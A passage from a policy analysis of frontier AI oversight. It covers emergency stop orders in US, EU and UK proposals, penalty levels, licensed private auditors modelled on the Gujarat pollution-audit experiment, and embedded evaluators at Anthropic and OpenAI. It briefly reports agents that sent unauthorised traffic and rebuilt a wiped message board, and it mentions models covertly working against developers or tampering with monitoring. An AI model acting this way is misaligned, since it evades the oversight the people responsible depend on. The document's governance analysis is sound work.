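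The order must state the conditions for ending it. A developer that thinks it has met those conditions can apply for release and must receive an answer within 14 days. The order also covers modified versions of the model and the developer's affiliates and successors, so the developer can't avoid it by changing the model slightly or selling it to a sister company. Unless the Secretary provides otherwise, the order also covers new models that someone bound by it trains substantially on the restricted model's outputs.

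### Checks on the Secretary

At the hearing, the Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order and give the developer all the information behind it. In June, by contrast, Anthropic had to guess which report had prompted the government's letter. The bill doesn't define "adequate evidence", though, and the Secretary may choose the hearing officer, so the department would be judging its own decision.

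The limits on court review are harder to defend. Until a final order exists, a court may consider a provisional order only if the developer claims that the emergency power itself, or the Secretary's position under the Act, is unconstitutional. A developer could therefore lose its main product for 45 days before any judge could review the evidence. If the Secretary let the provisional order lapse without issuing a final one, no judge would ever review it. The June restrictions on Anthropic lasted 18 days, well within the 45-day period.

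After a final order, the developer can sue in the federal district court in Washington, which must set a timetable within ten days. The order stays in force unless the court suspends it. The judge can overturn it if it is arbitrary or unlawful, but not just because the judge would have weighed the risk differently. That deference is reasonable for a technical judgment made in an emergency. Allowing a hearing before a judge in the second week, with the order still in force, would add little danger and make a politically motivated order much riskier to issue.

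Congress would receive a copy of every order within three days and a report twice a year. The public would see only final orders, renewals and rescissions, with redactions. An administration could keep its reasons for a provisional order from the public, although customers would notice that the model was no longer available.

Some supporters think the power comes too late. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification of AI companies, welcomed the bill but asked for more tools to make companies close gaps before a catastrophe is imminent. The bill may be broader than Fathom assumes, because it defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk. Under that definition, the risk has to exist now, but the disaster could be some way off. A court might still give "imminent" its ordinary meaning. Fathom is right that the bill gives officials no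 clear power to order a repair when a weakness is serious but not yet an emergency.

The exclusivity clause addresses the opposite fear, that officials will act too freely. No federal official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk except through this procedure. Any other restriction on those grounds would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue to stop it. The clause seems to be a response to the export controls that, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026), "temporarily blocked access to new models from Anthropic".

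However, the clause depends on the official's reason for acting. A Commerce Secretary who cited espionage, or hacking on less than a catastrophic scale, could argue that the clause didn't apply. The developer would then have to prove that catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the real reason, which is difficult if the letter gives no reasons. A stronger clause would cover any restriction based on a model's dangerous abilities, however the official describes the danger.

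These details may change, since Trahan is reworking the bill and may proceed without Obernolte. The changes Lau and colleagues describe concern state law, incident reports and audits, not emergency orders.

### Shutdown powers in the other three texts

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require companies to maintain the ability to stop a model from answering, cut off particular accounts and shut the whole system down. The Department of Homeland Security could use that ability in an emergency, after consulting the Commerce Department and the director of national intelligence. The FRONTIER Act has no equivalent requirement, so a company that received a valid order might need days to work out how to obey it.

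The Kill Switch Act permits an order only after an incident has occurred outside structured testing. If testers found that a model on sale could guide a novice through making a pathogen, the FRONTIER Act would probably permit an order, but the Kill Switch Act would not. Its trigger is otherwise very broad. It includes a model's pursuit of any goal that its developer or operator didn't intend, which could cover minor errors such as an agent reorganising the wrong folder. The requirement that an order be proportionate would have to exclude such cases.

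A developer would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, and five days without a reply would count as a refusal. The developer could go straight to a federal appeals court, without the 45-day wait in the FRONTIER Act. But the order has no expiry date, so it would be up to the company to get it lifted. If Congress passed both bills as introduced, the FRONTIER Act's exclusivity clause could make a Homeland Security order unenforceable in the gravest cases, because the Kill Switch Act doesn't contain the express reference that the clause requires. Ted Lieu, the Democrat who sponsored the Kill Switch Act, will join the House leadership in January, according to Broadband Breakfast, and so may be able to settle which department gets the power.

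The European Commission's *Article 93* permits the Commission to request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A developer that doesn't comply risks a fine. The Commission may first hold a structured dialogue with the company, which would be too slow in an emergency. Its procedural rules, in force since 10 August according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, add urgent interim measures. These let the Commission keep a model off the market if it sees a risk of serious damage and, on a first look, a breach of the AI Act.

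The need for a breach limits this power less than it might seem, because the Act already requires developers of the most powerful models to reduce severe risks. A model that poses such risks is therefore some evidence of a breach. The article on interim measures provides for neither an expiry date nor a prior hearing. A developer could, however, argue in the EU courts that procedural rules cannot create a power to ban a product when the Act itself mentions only requests.

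A withdrawal also stops only the supply of a model. The Act defines making a model available as supplying it for distribution or use on the EU market in the course of a commercial activity, according to SpringLex's *Article 93 Power to request measures*. Training and purely internal use are not supply, so they could continue. The Commission might try to restrict them by requesting measures to reduce risk, but it would first have to evaluate the model under Article 92.

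Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* describes a proposed British amendment that would let ministers turn off AI systems, or the data centres that run them, if they threatened lives, essential services or national security. The Labour MP Alex Sobel put it forward in spring 2026 with the support of 11 MPs and the campaign group ControlAI. Operators would have to install the necessary equipment, hold regular exercises, and fix the problem before restarting. Ministers would give as much notice as possible, and an operator could challenge the decision in the High Court. The government had not endorsed the plan.

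Control over hardware works even when the developer is unknown or refuses to cooperate. But a data centre usually serves many customers, so shutting it down to stop a dangerous model could also disable a payroll system or cut off a hospital's access to its records. The power also would not stop British customers from using a model hosted abroad.

### What a breach lasting 100 days could cost

Penalties for ignoring a rule or an order vary widely among these laws. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the European maximum as 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the maximum for any company with more than €500 million in turnover. The American bills set daily amounts, and California's SB 53 sets an amount per violation.

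For a developer with $20 billion in annual turnover and a single breach lasting 100 days, the ceilings are:

| Law | Breach of an ordinary duty | Defiance of an order to stop |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | $600 million | $600 million |
| FRONTIER Act | $100 million | $1 billion |
| AI Kill Switch Act | $200 million | $2 billion |
| SB 53 | $1 million | no such order |

The SB 53 figure holds only if the 100 days count as one violation. Several breaches would raise the American totals, but the authorities may impose less than the maximum.

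Such a developer takes in about $55 million a day, so the Californian penalty equals less than half an hour's revenue, the ordinary FRONTIER Act penalty about two days' and the European penalty 11 days'. The European ceiling does not depend on how long a breach lasts, while the FRONTIER Act's would rise by $1 million a day, reaching $600 million after 600 days. A company that released a model a week before finishing a required report would risk only $7 million under the federal bill.

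A company that cares only about money will obey a rule if the gain from breaking it is smaller than the penalty multiplied by the chance of having to pay. If that chance is one in four, the European maximum penalty deters this developer from breaches worth up to $150 million to it. The maximum penalty deters breaches worth up to $25 million under the FRONTIER Act, $50 million under the Kill Switch Act, and $250,000 under SB 53.

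Even small penalties may be enough for duties that are easy to obey, such as filing a quarterly summary on time. They are much too weak when telling the truth would delay a launch, since a few weeks' lead over a rival could easily be worth more than $25 million. Fixed penalties also deter less as companies grow. For a company with $100 billion in turnover, the European ceiling would be $3 billion, while the FRONTIER Act's would still be $100 million, which could bankrupt a small developer. Penalties set as a share of turnover would suit this industry better, perhaps with a daily charge to discourage delay.

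The daily penalty for defying an order can also be too small to deter a developer. If the forbidden model earned a third of this developer's turnover, obeying would cost about $18 million a day in lost sales, compared with a penalty of $10 million under the FRONTIER Act and $20 million under the Kill Switch Act. Because executives can treat a corporate fine as a business expense, the FRONTIER Act also relies on court orders and prison sentences. A court would have to order compliance once the government showed a violation, and anyone who wilfully broke an emergency order, or directed others to, could go to prison for up to ten years.

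The chance of having to pay depends on who can bring a case and for how long. State attorneys general who opt in could sue over ordinary breaches of the FRONTIER Act, even if the federal administration is friendly with the company. They could not sue over defiance of an emergency order, and a federal suit would put theirs on hold. In the EU, the Commission has five years to impose a fine. Steps such as an information request restart that period, up to a limit of ten years, not counting time in court. For models already on the market before August 2025, the Commission's enforcement powers begin only in August 2027, according to PPC Land. Refusing an information request is punishable on its own, so a developer can't avoid all risk of a fine by hiding the evidence of a worse breach (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

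### A model that anyone can already run

None of these powers can recall a model once its developer has published the weights. Suppose 50,000 people have downloaded a model before officials discover that it can help build a biological weapon. A FRONTIER Act order could make the developer take down the files, stop running the model for customers and stop work on its successor. It would also bind people who knew of the order and acted together with the developer, but probably not someone who had downloaded the model independently.

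The Kill Switch Act might cover a large cloud company that runs an open-weight model for paying customers, but its revenue test would exclude a laboratory that gives its model away. In an August interview carried in his office's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), Rep. Ted Lieu argued that the bill was urgent because advanced closed-weight models were already hacking companies.

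European law counts free supply in the course of business as making a model available, so the Commission could ask a company to withdraw an open release. That would stop new downloads from the developer, but not the use of existing copies. The British power would be more effective against existing copies, because ministers could turn off any copy in a British data centre, whoever was running it. This could matter for the largest models, which need expensive hardware, but would matter less for a compressed version that runs on an office computer.

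A stop order for an open-weight model is mostly useful before the weights are published. After that, authorities have to defend against misuse, for example by repairing the software the model can attack or by screening DNA orders for dangerous sequences.

### A model that hospitals depend on

Closed models are easy to turn off, but doing so can harm people who rely on them. Suppose hospitals use a model to spot strokes on brain scans, and officials learn that criminals are using the same model to attack power companies. Shutting it down would stop the attacks but delay treatment for some patients.

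The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary avoid most of that harm. An order can apply to particular people, purposes or means of access, and it can allow use to continue under stated safeguards, so the hospitals could keep the model while everyone else lost it. But the bill doesn't require the Secretary to consider how a shutdown would affect people who rely on the model. A court might find an order arbitrary if the Secretary ignored them, but not until the final order, which could come six weeks after a stroke patient needed the model.

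The Kill Switch Act deals with this more directly. When writing the rules, the department would have to consider the danger of disrupting critical infrastructure and whether to require gradual measures, such as slowing a model down, disabling one ability, or moving users to a backup or an earlier version. An earlier version would often be the best choice for a hospital, because the doctors there already know how it behaves. The developer would have to warn users where practicable, but only after receiving an order.

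An order can spare the hospitals only if the developer can identify them quickly. The June letter covered only foreign nationals, yet Anthropic responded by cutting off every customer. A hospital may also buy the model through a software supplier whose single account serves hundreds of other businesses. The ability to suspend particular accounts and users makes a narrow order practical. The Kill Switch Act would require this ability, and Congress should add the same requirement to the FRONTIER Act. Hospitals should also test whether they can work for a few days without the model, since an ordinary technical failure could cut off access just as suddenly.

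### What liability to victims adds

Fines go to the state, so a company whose network an agent has wrecked gets nothing from them. If the company can sue the developer, it may recover its losses without waiting for an official to act. Damages also grow with the harm. If the 100-day breach led to $3 billion of damage and the victims won in full, the developer would owe 30 times the FRONTIER Act's ordinary maximum fine.

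The July bill gives victims no new right to sue developers, but it leaves generally applicable state law in place, so they could still sue a developer for negligence. The bill restricts claims against the licensed bodies that verify developers' precautions. A verifier would be liable for a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed only if its wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. A business that only lost money could recover nothing from the verifier.

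Ordinary negligence law leaves it unclear who is liable when an agent causes damage, because the developer, the company that deployed the agent and the user who gave the instruction can all blame one another. The victim usually has to prove what went wrong from records that one of them holds. The Kill Switch Act would help a little by requiring a developer under an order to preserve the model's weights and operating data. Lau and colleagues report that the business group Leadership Now Project wants liability rules as well as a power to halt dangerous models.

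Liability is probably most useful for harms that are large but that the developer can still afford to compensate. It does not help when a company hides a near miss, because nobody has suffered a loss they could claim for.

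## Private auditors under public licence

Officials cannot judge whether a developer's precautions are good enough until someone has examined them, and few governments employ many people who can do so. One response is for the government to set the result it wants and license private organisations to check for it, with each developer legally required to hire one. The FRONTIER Act would apply this system to the largest developers, with IVOs as the licensed organisations.

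### Regulatory markets

Gillian Hadfield, now at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, now at Anthropic, set out the idea in 2019 and called it regulatory markets. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) argues that existing approaches tend to fail in one of two ways. Legislatures and agencies struggle to turn a legal duty into technical requirements quickly enough to keep up with AI. If they leave the job to industry bodies, private companies end up making the political choice of how much safety to trade for speed or profit.

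In a regulatory market, the government states the outcome it wants. This can be a number, such as how often a bank's AI approves fraudulent transactions, or a principle, such as a reasonably low accident rate for self-driving cars. The government then licenses several private regulators, and each regulated company must buy the services of one. The private regulator picks its own methods. For a bank, it might build software that samples transactions and checks how the AI handled them. The government audits the private regulators against the outcome and can revoke the licence of one that fails.

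Competition should produce better and cheaper methods, but it could also produce lenient regulators, since a company may prefer whichever one finds the fewest problems. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), the first version of the proposal, rules out competition over how well private regulators achieve the public goal. The government must hold all of them to the same result, so it needs a way to measure that result.

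That is feasible for bank fraud, because a bank handles thousands of transactions a day, but catastrophes are too rare. Suppose a careless verifier lets each of its five clients run a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe every year. After ten years, there is still a 95% chance that nothing has happened, and the verifier's record looks as good as a careful one's. Fathom, which developed the IVO model, describes a market of verifiers "accountable for real-world outcomes". For catastrophe, the outcome that matters most, officials would mostly have to judge the verifier's methods instead, which requires some of the expertise that the scheme was supposed to let them do without. Incident reports would help a little, because escapes and near misses are more common than disasters.

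### Keeping promises and making good ones

A developer might promise in its safety framework to do 20 hours of expert testing for hacking ability before each release. It complies by doing the 20 hours, even though a competent tester might need 200 to find the dangerous behaviour. Compliance auditors check whether the company did what it promised, while adequacy assessors judge whether the framework, and everything else the company does about risk, is good enough. The July version of the FRONTIER Act requires both compliance audits and adequacy assessments, from different groups of companies.

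| | Compliance audit | Adequacy assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Did the developer substantially follow its own framework? | Do its framework, governance, monitoring and repairs keep catastrophic risk acceptable? |
| Developers covered | large and very large | very large only |
| Who does the work | a competent outsider, with no licence | an IVO licensed by the Commerce Department |
| Frequency | yearly | continuing, with a report at least every six months |
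| First recipient of the report | the developer | the developer and the Under Secretary, at the same time |

Compliance audits alone would give companies a reason to promise little, because a vague framework is easier to follow than a demanding one. The bill limits this by requiring the Under Secretary to set minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days. These must cover listed topics, such as how the company sets risk thresholds and secures its model weights, but the bill doesn't specify how strict they should be.

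The June discussion draft would have had licensed IVOs do both jobs for every frontier developer with revenue above $500 million, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan. Under the July bill, a developer that had spent $9 billion on AI in three years would fall just short of the very large tier and need only the compliance audit. The developer would have to explain in its framework how it uses outsiders to assess its safeguards, but it would choose the terms, and no licensed body would judge whether the result was adequate. The July bill would also bar states from filling that gap with their own audit rules, according to another summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan.

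### How an IVO would work

The bill, H.R. 9925, had five original cosponsors (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Outside auditing is one of its less controversial parts. In September, Saxena reported that Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, had named it among the ideas that both large developers and safety advocates support (*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). The bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, where the Democrat Frank Pallone is in line to take the chair in January (Keith, *Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections*, 2026). The details below come from the July text, published by the Office of Rep. Trahan. Trahan's revision would change the audit provisions.

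An organisation that wants a licence submits a plan to the Under Secretary. The plan describes the tests and measurements the applicant would use, how it would prescribe repairs and check them, how it would keep its methods up to date, which subcontractors it would hire and what qualifications its staff have. The Under Secretary may grant the licence only after finding that every part of the plan is adequate and that the applicant is independent of the AI industry. Panels of experts on particular risks can advise on the decision.

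The Under Secretary must revoke the licence if the IVO misled officials in its plan, materially departed from it, lost its independence, broke its duties under the Act or let its methods become obsolete. The IVO also loses the licence if a model it verified turns out to lack acceptable safeguards. It can then keep the licence only by showing that it reported the weakness and recommended an adequate repair, and that the developer failed to carry it out. This gives an IVO a good reason to report weaknesses in writing, and perhaps to recommend more than is necessary. The incentive is weaker if the IVO expects nobody to discover the weakness.

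Very large developers would have to hire an IVO within a year of the first licence. If the bill became law on 1 July 2027 and the first IVO got its licence on 1 April 2028, they would have until 1 April 2029 to hire one, and the first report might not arrive until October 2029. The deadline would apply to all of them even if the first IVO could take only one client.

*National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, an opinion newsletter from amuse on X, warns about the shortage, comparing the system to a city where three firms inspect every bridge and an appointment takes nine months. The comparison exaggerates the problem, because IVOs do not approve releases and a developer can launch a model while the assessment is under way. But a company that couldn't find an available IVO would face a penalty of up to $1 million a day, and the bill makes no clear exception for this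 situation.

Once hired, the IVO can ask for unredacted documents, staff, systems and anything else it reasonably needs, and the developer must respond in good time. The developer may impose security rules, but only narrow ones that protect trade secrets and confidential business information. If it restricts the IVO's access in a way that matters, the report must describe the restriction. For a report delivered on 1 March, the sequence would be:

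- On 1 March, the IVO sends the report to the developer and the Under Secretary simultaneously, so the developer can't negotiate over the final version before officials see it.
- By 15 March, the developer tells the IVO in writing how it is carrying out the recommended repairs.
- By 22 March, if the reply came on the last day, the IVO gives a signed opinion on whether those steps are enough.
- By 31 March, the developer sends the Under Secretary the main findings and the IVO's opinion, and publishes a redacted copy of the original report.

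The bill does not require the developer to publish the opinion of 22 March, so readers could learn that the IVO had found a weakness but not whether it considered the developer's response adequate.

Between reports, the IVO must file a supplementary report within seven days if it concludes that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds, perhaps because a model has gained a new ability. If it finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter within 72 hours to the Commerce Secretary, who then considers an emergency order. The Under Secretary can demand an extra assessment at any time, for example after a serious incident.

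The bill fines a developer that refuses access, misses a deadline or misrepresents its response, but the list of violations does not include leaving a weakness unrepaired. A developer could promise a partial fix, receive an opinion that it was inadequate, and do nothing more. In Hadfield and Clark's model, the private regulator could itself penalise a company for breaking the rules. An IVO can refer breaches of the Act to prosecutors, but failing to follow its advice may not be a breach.

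### Immunity and fees

Victims of a catastrophe could sue an IVO only for wilful misconduct, not for negligence, however gross. They would have to prove the misconduct with clear and convincing evidence, and an IVO that met its obligations under the Act and the applicable rules would be protected from liability as a matter of law. The bill takes its definition of wilful misconduct from the law that shields makers of vaccines and drugs in a public health emergency.

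The protection is this wide because an auditor's potential losses far exceed its fees. A fairly thorough audit might cost about $1 million, and the bill's definition of catastrophe starts at $1 billion of property damage, so a single successful claim could consume the fees from 1,000 audits. Few organisations would enter the market on those terms, and few insurers would cover them.

But the threat of a lawsuit also helps make auditors careful. The immunity covers only losses from a catastrophe, so a developer could presumably still sue its IVO for leaking a trade secret. An IVO would then face more legal risk for upsetting its client than for endangering the public. Capping damages at, say, ten times the yearly fee would keep the risk insurable while still giving the IVO a financial reason to be careful.

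The bill is less clear about who pays the IVO. The developer "shall retain" one, which suggests that the developer pays, but the provisions on IVOs never state this. The developer may pay the auditor for its annual compliance audit, but payment may not depend on the result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The bill leaves the equivalent rules for IVOs to the Under Secretary, who must at least require them to disclose their sources of funding.

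### How much an audit can establish

An IVO that spends three weeks with a chatbot and one that spends three years inside the company could both report finding no serious problem. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers can tell such findings apart. Each level indicates how much the auditor relied on the company's own claims.

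| Level | What the auditor does | What could still escape notice | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | tests one system for weeks; reads selected documents; mostly believes the company | gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | works for months; repeats some of the company's tests; interviews staff in several departments | problems in areas it did not sample; hidden training runs | $1 million or more |
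| AAL-3, high | stays for years with full access to models and authority to examine anything | very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | verifies hardware and records continuously, with several independent teams | evasion methods that nobody has yet thought of | several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI generally and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026, they considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible, but thought both might become possible during 2027 with enough investment. They stress that the cost estimates are very uncertain.

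They also want auditors to examine the whole company. An accurate finding that the public chatbot is safe may still mislead readers about the company, which might be running a more capable model internally with fewer restrictions. The FRONTIER Act follows this advice, since its assessments cover governance and internal use as well as products on sale, but it sets no level of assurance. The IVO's access rights and continuing role resemble AAL-3, but an IVO that depended on its client's fees would not qualify, because AAL-3 requires the auditor's payment to come from someone other than the company it audits.

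### Why not government auditors

Brundage and colleagues argue against relying mainly on governments for audits, though they accept that public agencies can test models well. Governments struggle to recruit and keep enough specialists, and to adapt as fast as the technology changes. An auditor also needs long-term access to a company's secrets. A government that already regulates AI, buys it and uses it for national security would gain still more power if it also officially judged which companies are safe. Brundage and colleagues do want governments to set minimum standards, accredit auditors and punish negligent ones.

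The argument about expertise is weaker than it looks. The paper estimates that only a few hundred people worked full time on specialised testing of frontier AI safety at the end of 2025. Apollo Research, a well-known private tester, had 15 to 20 staff, while Britain's AISI had more than 100 technical staff. Private auditors may grow faster once the law guarantees them customers. Some of the paper's contributors work for organisations that could sell these audits, including Apollo, and not every author endorsed every claim.

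The argument about power became stronger in June 2026, when Commerce restricted Anthropic's models on evidence that outsiders could not examine. A private auditor with full access could have provided a second account of the facts. The FRONTIER Act only partly protects such an account. It requires IVOs to be independent of the AI industry but includes much less on independence from the government, and the Commerce Secretary appoints the official who can revoke their licences. An administration could threaten to find an IVO's methods obsolete in order to get a harsher report on one company or a kinder report on another.

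### The auditors of Gujarat

A long-standing complaint about private auditing is that companies will hire whichever auditor is likely to approve of them. The best experimental evidence comes from factory pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat, where highly polluting plants have had to submit a yearly audit since 1996 by a private firm they choose and pay. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment, run with the state regulator, on all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions.

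The existing system had safeguards, but they had not worked. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off anyone who filed false reports. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so auditors were probably often not taking all the measurements they reported.

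The researchers randomly placed about half the plants in a reformed system with four changes:

- The researchers, rather than the plant, assigned the auditor, and did so at random.
- A central fund paid a flat 45,000 rupees per audit, enough to do the work properly.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

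The researchers also had the same engineers repeat readings at some of the plants under the old system to check how honest the auditors there were. At those plants, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading within the legal limit, and many of the false figures were just below it, where they would attract little attention. Auditors in the reformed system were 80% less likely to file a false pass. Firms that worked in both systems at once reported more truthfully in the reformed one, so the improvement did not come merely from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

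The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary), with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants. Those plants had the most to lose from an honest audit because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. They expect the parts to depend on one another. If plants still choose their auditors, auditors benefit from a reputation for leniency even when someone repeats a few of their readings as a check. If outsiders assign the auditor but the fee doesn't cover the work, the auditor will still cut corners.

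### What the FRONTIER Act takes from it

| Reform in Gujarat | July version of the FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|
| An outsider assigns the auditor at random | No. The developer picks any licensed IVO. |
| A central fund pays a fixed fee | No. The developer presumably pays, and no rule sets the fee. |
| Independent experts repeat a random 20% of readings | In part. The Under Secretary may order an assessment to reproduce findings but need not do so. |
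| Accurate auditors earn more | No. An IVO that misses a serious weakness can lose its licence. |

The bill therefore adopts one of the four reforms in a weaker form. Its main protections, a licence and the threat of losing it, resemble those that failed in Gujarat. They may work better here because an IVO must show officials its methods in advance, give them its full report and have a senior person sign it. A careless auditor would also be easier to notice among three or four IVOs than among the 42 audit firms in the first year of the Gujarat study.

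### A market with a handful of clients

An IVO with few clients depends more on each of them. If it had two that paid equal fees, it would lose half its income if one left. In other fields, according to Brundage and colleagues, the threshold for concern in independence rules is commonly 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees coming from a single client. With clients that paid equal fees, an IVO would need at least seven to stay under 15% and eleven to stay under 10%. The United States may not have seven very large developers, let alone seven for each IVO.

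Finance is a closer parallel than textile plants. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two credit-rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The two agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more where the first agency seemed to have more business at stake. An IVO might therefore be under more pressure than a Gujarati auditor was, which strengthens the case for having someone other than the audited company choose and pay it.

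Random assignment would still work with few companies. If five developers each drew one of three IVOs for a fixed term of three years, no developer could dismiss a strict IVO or reward a lenient one with another contract. A random draw would also stop officials from sending a hostile IVO to a company they disliked. The main drawbacks are that a new IVO would have to learn about the company every three years and that more outsiders would see its secrets.

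The cost of assessments is not much of an obstacle. If each cost $5 million a year, five would cost $25 million. A company that only just qualified as very large would have spent $10 billion on AI over three years, or about $3.3 billion a year, so its $5 million share would be about 0.15% of its annual AI spending. Brundage and colleagues list a regulator-run fund, an industry levy and payment by insurers as possible alternatives to fees from the audited company. They don't choose between them because there is little evidence on how well each works, but they wanted to see progress by the end of 2026. A fund would not remove every temptation, since an assessor might still hope for a job at the developer. Brundage and colleagues therefore also recommend a waiting period before people move between assessor and developer, and a ban on lead auditors holding shares in the company they audit.

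Repeat checks are the hardest part of the Gujarat audits to transfer to AI. In Gujarat, a second engineer could measure the same chimney ten days later and compare the readings. No instrument measures whether a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and two honest IVOs could reach opposite conclusions. But a second team could check many of the facts behind that judgment, for example by rerunning a test for hacking ability or confirming that the company reviewed the alarms it said it had. The Under Secretary could use an existing power under the bill to order such checks on a random fifth of each report's factual findings, and use disagreements to decide which IVO needs closer attention.

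Even honest reports might affect developers' behaviour less than they affected the plants'. The dirtiest plants cut pollution because the regulator could fine them, close them or cut off their electricity after a bad reading. Under the July bill, a developer with a bad report would face embarrassment, worried customers and perhaps a stronger negligence claim after an accident, but no penalty for the weakness itself until it became an emergency.

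## Continuous supervision inside the companies

The July version of the FRONTIER Act gives nobody clear power to make a developer fix a weakness in its precautions that breaks no rule and is not yet an emergency, even if an IVO finds it. Such weaknesses are common in banks and nuclear plants, and regulators there deal with them through supervision, the continuing oversight of a firm by officials who have access to its information and discretion in how they respond. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each invited outside experts to work inside the company as embedded assessors. Amodei had promised this in his September essay, citing bank supervision as a precedent.

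### Examiners in banks and inspectors at reactors

The largest American banks have examiners assigned to them all year. The examiners read internal risk reports, question managers, check samples of loans and compare the bank with its competitors. They then rate the bank from 1 (best) to 5 (worst) on its capital, assets, management, earnings, liquidity and exposure to market movements. The bank's directors see the rating, but the bank is not allowed to publish it. Secrecy lets examiners write bluntly without frightening depositors, and it makes managers more willing to show examiners problems.

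An examiner who finds a problem can increase the pressure in steps. As the American system stood in 2023, the main ones were:

- a "matter requiring attention", a written finding that the bank had to resolve;
- a "matter requiring immediate attention", for more urgent problems;
- a memorandum of understanding, a confidential agreement in which the bank's board promised specific repairs;
- a formal order, usually public, which the regulator could enforce with fines.

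Examiners could take the early steps without proving that a bank had broken a law. Banks had good reason to respond because the examiners would return, and a poor rating could block a merger or raise the price of deposit insurance.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations resident inspectors at operating American nuclear power plants. A federal regulation requires the operator to give them free office space and the same immediate access to the plant that regular employees have. The operator must also make sure nobody announces an inspector's arrival. Most safety findings are public, unlike bank ratings. The commission grades them by colour from green to red, and worse grades lead to more inspections. Nuclear regulation has therefore long included employee-like access, which a reactor operator has no right to withdraw.

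### The case for supervising frontier developers

*Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, argues that companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta need this kind of oversight. Because supervisors hold real power, sometimes with limited accountability, the paper proposes using supervision only when no other form of regulation can achieve the goal, the goal matters more than the risks of giving officials discretion, and supervision could achieve it. It concludes that frontier AI meets these conditions because no other approach can both preserve the benefits of innovation and avoid the dangers.

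The Hugging Face breach supports the claim that other forms of regulation fall short. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) draws on a UN-mandated panel's account of the events before the breach. OpenAI's engineers saw some unauthorised traffic from the agents in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. When the company wiped the agents' message board, the agents built a new one within days of the tests restarting. To require a report of that traffic, a legislator would have had to foresee the message board, whereas a supervisor would only have had to hear about the traffic, find the explanation unconvincing and ask for a better one.

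OpenAI's engineers missed the significance, and an official might have too. But the official would have had no launch date to meet, and might have seen something similar at another company.

The same discretion makes supervisors hard to hold to account. A court can review an emergency order because it is written down, but it may have nothing to review if an examiner just remarks that the regulator would be more comfortable with a launch a month later. A company that must deal with the same examiner next year also has a reason not to complain. Because the dealings are confidential, competitors can't tell whether they get equal treatment, and voters can't tell whether the supervisor is doing anything. These conditions would also make it easier for an official to influence a chatbot's political answers.

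Some easy-to-add protections would give others a chance to notice a supervisor's bad judgments, though they would not ensure that those judgments are correct. Examiners could put any request to delay or alter a model in writing and name the hazard behind it. A separate office could hear appeals, and a legislative committee could read a sample of the files each year.

### Six people at Anthropic and four organisations at OpenAI

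METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that has tested models for the leading developers for years. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR employees now had company computers, office space and access to internal systems. Their access is roughly the same as that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic's staff may share information with the METR employees as they would with a colleague working on alignment risk.

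Customer data, legally privileged material and the architecture of the models remain off limits. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic fears leaks of the architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies, but says it generally tries to share such details when the stakes justify it. METR is the only evaluator in the top tier of a three-tier scheme. In the bottom tier, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio reviews one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

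OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which divides the work among four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. Apollo Research will assess whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will check the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help monitor training.

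The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes many of the detailed terms, which differ considerably from Anthropic's.

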